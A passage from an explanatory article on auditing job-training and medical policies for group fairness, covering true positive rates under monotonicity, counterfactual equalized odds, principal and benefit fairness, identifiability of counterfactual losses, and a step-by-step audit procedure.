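The policies that Kallus and Zhou audit do not necessarily cause the harm he found. If θ is zero or higher and the estimates are accurate, the policy leaves out everyone whose CATE is negative. It is then impossible to prove from the data that the policy harms anyone, although it still may.

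Even so, negative effects among the people left out distort the TPR calculated under monotonicity. Suppose a policy treats 20 responders in a group. Among the people it leaves out, treatment would add 10 jobs for one kind of person and remove 5 for another. The formula counts 20 + 10 − 5 = 25 responders and gives a TPR of 80%. But the number of responders of either kind can't be negative. If there is no more harm than the data require, the second kind has no responders, so the group has 20 + 10 = 30 and the TPR is 67%.

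The formula therefore overstates how well a group does, and the error is larger if the group contains more people with negative effects. Correcting it would widen the age gap if older job-seekers are overrepresented among those people, and narrow it if younger ones are. Kallus did not break his results down by age, gender or nationality, but he suggested that analysts start by comparing people whose estimated effect is zero or negative with the rest of the population. Comparing their ages would show which way the correction goes.

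## What an auditor of welfare or medical programmes can conclude

Suppose an audit finds that a job-training policy reaches 67% of the responders in one group and 50% in another, and that the gap remains under any plausible assumption about how much harm the training does. The audit would not settle whether the gap is unfair. Kallus and Zhou discuss that question in an appendix to the preprint, where they also warn that they don't use "disparate impact" in its legal sense. They use it for differences between groups in how often a policy reaches the right people. In American discrimination law, the phrase refers to a neutral-looking practice that burdens a protected group more than others, and there may be no case law that applies it to extra help.

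### Whether a gap is unfair

Kallus and Zhou base their case for the TPR on Matthew Adler's book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*, in which a person has a claim to an intervention if they would be better off with it than without it. Responders therefore have a claim to training, and a group's TPR is the share of its claims that the policy meets. The claim depends on the person's own outcomes with and without training, not on the average for people with similar records. A responder with an unpromising record has as good a claim as any other, although the agency can't recognize it. So even a policy that puts as many people as possible into work can be open to complaint.

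However, the TPR depends partly on how much each group benefits on average. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, give a hypothetical example in which clinicians can operate on half of their cancer patients. Surgery saves more lives when the disease is severe, and at any severity it saves the same share of men as of women. The clinicians operate on everyone above a certain severity, regardless of sex. They operate on 88% of the men whom surgery would save but only 50% of the women, because regular screening catches women's cancers earlier, so fewer women are above the cut-off.

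It is hard to see early diagnosis as an injustice to women, but the clinicians in the example decide to correct for it by treating each woman as though her cancer were as advanced as a comparable man's. If they operated on half of each sex, they would reach 65% of the men and 79% of the women whom surgery would save, which reverses the gap. They would save 11.6 lives per hundred patients instead of 12.5.

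Kallus and Zhou make a similar point about job training. It may help one ethnic group less because employers discriminate against its members. It may also help them less because more of them want jobs where the main obstacle is a lack of skills, which help with job search doesn't fix. Discrimination is troubling and a difference in the jobs people want may not be, but either could produce the same effects and TPR gap. Telling them apart requires data on employers and occupations, and agreement about what causes what.

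The TPR also counts all responders equally, however badly off they are. Kallus and Zhou cite a large trial of intensive help for extremely poor households, in which the poorest seemed to gain the least in lasting income. A policy that ranks people by expected gain would put the poorest last there. Someone who gives priority to the worst off would object, whatever the TPRs were. Others object to targeting itself, because eligibility rules are hard to enforce and a bigger budget may do more good than better targeting.

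Kallus and Zhou offer their formulas mainly for assessing gaps, not for removing them automatically. An agency could equalize the true positive rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but Kallus and Zhou told their reviewers that this is controversial and not necessarily beneficial. With a fixed budget, doing so moves places to people who are expected to gain less. If employers' discrimination makes training less effective for a group, giving that group more places also doesn't address the discrimination.

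Collecting more information about applicants may be a better remedy. In the invented job-training example, everyone in group B gains 15 points. Suppose a new question on the application form separated the half of the group who gain 25 points from the half who gain 5. If training harms nobody, giving group B's places to the first half would raise the group's TPR from 50% to 83% and get more people into work.

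### Measures that a trial can determine

One of Kallus and Zhou's reviewers doubted that fairness should rest on measures that even unlimited experiments can't determine, but thought the debate worth having. Kallus and Zhou replied in their NeurIPS author response that they had added bounds for this reason.

An auditor can sometimes find a disparity from a range of possible gaps. Kallus and Zhou consider it strong evidence of a disparity if even the smallest possible gap is above zero. They add that a large maximum gap should concern a responsible decision-maker, but that test is too easy to fail, since without a limit on harm the maximum will be large for most policies. In the invented example, the trial alone is consistent with any gap from −42 to +58 points. Every narrower range depends on a judgement that harm is rare, so the strength of the reply to the reviewer depends on the reasons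 for that judgement.

Other measures avoid the problem by comparing something else. Coston and colleagues proposed counterfactual equalized odds in 2020. It requires a policy to treat the groups equally often among people who would have the same outcome without the intervention:

P(Z=1 | Y(0), A) = P(Z=1 | Y(0))

A trial can determine whether counterfactual equalized odds holds, because the untreated participants show how Y(0) varies with the recorded features, and the policy depends only on those features. The policy in the invented example satisfies it. In every row 30% of people would find work unaided, so in both groups the policy trains half of those who would be out of work without training and half of those who would not. Yet if training harms nobody, the policy reaches 67% of A's responders and only 50% of B's. This gap is possible because counterfactual equalized odds concerns who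 needs a job, and many people who need one would not get one through training.

Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, take both potential outcomes into account. Principal fairness requires that, within each of the four types of person, the decision does not depend on the group. Their example is a judge who decides whether to detain people before trial:

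| Type | New crime if released | New crime if detained | People in group A | People in group B | Share detained, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | yes | yes | 150 | 100 | 80% |
| Preventable | yes | no | 140 | 160 | 50% |
| Backlash | no | yes | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Safe | no | no | 150 | 200 | 20% |

The judge's decisions satisfy principal fairness but not counterfactual equalized odds. Among people who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 66% in group A and 62% in group B, because a larger share of those in A are dangerous.

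If detention is the intervention and the good outcome is no new crime, the preventable people are the responders, and the TPR is 50% in both groups. But the TNR is 50% in A and 59% in B, because the TNR combines the other three types, and their proportions differ between the groups. Principal fairness guarantees equal TPRs, but not equal TNRs. It also distinguishes people the intervention harms from those for whom it makes no difference.

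Plecko and Bareinboim proved that principal fairness cannot be identified from experiments or observational records in general, but can be if monotonicity holds. They prefer benefit fairness, which requires that people with the same conditional average treatment effect (CATE) have the same chance of treatment whatever their group. An auditor can check this with a trial, but any policy that treats everyone above a single CATE threshold passes, including the clinicians' original rule. An auditor can therefore use benefit fairness to detect whether an agency favours one group among people with equal expected gains, but not to detect the gaps that concern Kallus and Zhou, which arise even when an agency ranks everyone correctly.

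### Why a trial cannot count missed responders

Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, work out which measures of this general kind a trial can determine. They assign each person a loss, a number that depends on the decision d and on both potential outcomes. The average loss under a policy is its risk. A loss is additive if it can take the form

loss = w₀(d, Y(0)) + w₁(d, Y(1)) + v(Y(0), Y(1))

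Each w involves only one potential outcome. The last term, v, may combine both potential outcomes but must not depend on the decision. All three terms may also vary with the person's features.

Koch and Imai prove that, given ignorability and overlap, the differences in risk between policies are identifiable if and only if the loss is additive. The term v is the same under every policy, so it cancels from any comparison. The risk of each policy is identifiable on its own only if the loss can be written without v.

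One possible loss is 1 for each responder who goes untrained. Responder status is Y(1)(1 − Y(0)) = Y(1) − Y(1)Y(0), which is 1 for responders and 0 for everyone else. The average of Y(1)Y(0) is p₁₁, the share of people who would work either way, which a trial doesn't generally reveal. Y(1)Y(0) enters the loss only when the person goes untrained, so its contribution depends on the decision and can't be moved into v. The loss is therefore not additive, and a trial can't generally show which of two policies leaves more responders untrained.

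Under monotonicity, Y(1) ≥ Y(0), so Y(1)Y(0) = Y(0) and responder status simplifies to Y(1) − Y(0), which doesn't involve the product of the two potential outcomes. Koch and Imai show that monotonicity makes every loss additive when outcomes are yes-or-no.

Some losses are additive even without that assumption. One example is a loss of 1 for each untrained responder and each trained anti-responder. The part that depends on the decision is −d(Y(1) − Y(0)), and the product appears only in v. An auditor can therefore use a trial to tell which of two policies makes fewer of these mistakes in total, but not how many either makes. In the invented example, with 100 people in each row, training everyone with X=1 leads to 10 fewer mistakes than training everyone with X=0, however the outcomes with and without training are paired.

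This works only because both mistakes count equally. If missing a responder is weighted differently from harming an anti-responder, the loss is no longer additive. An auditor who accepts only identifiable averages therefore has to treat the two mistakes as equally bad.

The TPR is a ratio of two averages, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. A ratio can be known even when its parts are not. For example, a lottery that gives everyone a 50% chance of a place has an expected TPR of 50%, however many responders there are. Kallus and Zhou's Proposition 1 is still the relevant result for the TPR.

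### Welfare programmes and medical treatments

Kallus and Zhou mention healthcare as a field that personalizes interventions, but their paper contains no medical data. Its main assumption, monotonicity, is also harder to defend in medicine. They consider it reasonable for programmes that provide an extra benefit or service. The later evidence from France shows that even job counselling can leave some people worse off, though harm from extra services may still be rare. Drugs and operations often injure people, and Plecko and Bareinboim accept that the known risks of surgery are a good reason to question monotonicity.

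What an auditor can conclude also depends on the outcome. In his ICML paper, Kallus gives the example of stroke patients who take anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. The effect on a patient's risk of dying may be unknown, but the drug can only make a haemorrhage more likely, so monotonicity holds in reverse for that outcome. For each group, an auditor could estimate what share of the patients who would bleed because of the drug are treated under a policy. That would compare the groups' exposure to a side effect, but it would not show whether the policy reaches the patients whose lives the drug would save.

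Medicine has some easy cases. If a disease kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, for example, nearly every treated survivor is a responder.

Many doctors would also reject the idea that both mistakes are equally bad. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, study decisions under the principle "do no harm", which they interpret as meaning that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Let g be the value of saving a patient and l the cost of killing one. If the treatment itself costs nothing, the best rule is to treat when

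τ ≥ (l/g − 1) × p₁₀

When l equals g, the right-hand side is zero and the doctor needs to know only τ. When l is twice g, the doctor should treat only if τ is at least p₁₀. This means the treatment must help at least twice as many people as it harms, and a trial generally can't determine whether it does.

Ben-Michael and colleagues instead choose the policy whose worst possible result, compared with some alternative, is least bad. The choice depends heavily on the alternative. In the invented job-training example, the trial's results are consistent with training harming anywhere from 0% to 30% of each row. If harm counts double, a planner who compares the worst case with training nobody would train nobody. A planner who compares it with the best policy possible under full knowledge would train people whose CATE is above 15 points and leave out those below. This planner would train group A's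 members with X=1, leave out its members with X=0, and be indifferent about all of group B.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to right heart catheterization, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors insert a tube into the pulmonary artery. The data cover 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had the procedure. They estimated that it raised the risk of death within 30 days by 4.5 percentage points on average. Using it on almost nobody could mean failing to save up to 25% of patients, while using it on almost everyone could kill up to 30%.

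These are worst cases rather than estimates, but they show how little the data rule out. If the average effect is right, at least 4.5% of patients would die because of the procedure, so monotonicity is not a reasonable starting assumption.

Doctors, not chance, decided who had the procedure, so the estimate also depends on ignorability.

Plecko and Bareinboim's audit of mechanical ventilation has the same problem. They used the records of 50,827 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, 5,404 of whom were put on a ventilator. Men were about 2.2 percentage points more likely than women to get one. They divided patients into ten bands by estimated benefit, and women were less likely to get a ventilator in every band. Giving the same number of ventilators to the patients with the highest estimated benefit would have cut the overall gap to about 0.9 points.

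This suggests possible bias, but a doctor at the bedside sees more than the model included, which was only age, sex, a general severity score, breathing rate and a measure of blood oxygen. The measure of benefit was also based on oxygen levels over the next three hours, not on survival. The audit compares men and women with similar estimated benefit, so it doesn't show what share of the patients who needed a ventilator to survive received one.

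### Carrying out an audit

An auditor who wants to use Kallus and Zhou's method could proceed as follows.

1. **Define the question before seeing any results.** This means specifying the policy, the groups, the outcome and its deadline, and whether "treatment" means offering a place or taking it up. As Imai and Jiang point out, a decision can be fair with respect to one outcome and unfair with respect to another.
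2. **Check the data.** The best source is a randomized trial that covers the kinds of people the policy will affect and records their group. Records of ordinary practice will do only if ignorability is plausible. Each group also needs enough responders. With an average effect of 2.3 points, as in France, and no harm, a group would need more than 17,000 members to include 400.
3. **Look for harm.** A clearly negative CATE for some kinds of people rules out monotonicity and sets a minimum for the cap B.
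4. **Calculate the gap for a series of caps.** The auditor should report the cap at which the direction of the gap becomes uncertain, and say that it applies to each kind of person and not to the population as a whole. Both ends of each range also need a margin for sampling error.
5. **Report what the data do determine.** This includes the share of each group that the policy treats, the average effect in each group, and the share treated among those who would do badly without help. Readers who reject the cap can still use these figures.
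6. **Investigate the cause of any gap.** One group may gain less on average, or the recorded features may predict its members' responses less well. Better data could help with the second problem but may not help with the first.

Even a careful audit generally can't identify the individual responders whom the policy left out. A range for the gap that includes zero isn't evidence that the groups fare equally well, since the same range may include a large gap in either direction. If the range excludes zero under every plausible cap, the auditor can conclude that the policy reaches responders in one group less often. That doesn't show that anyone discriminated or broke the law, or that moving programme places from one group to the other would do more good than harm.
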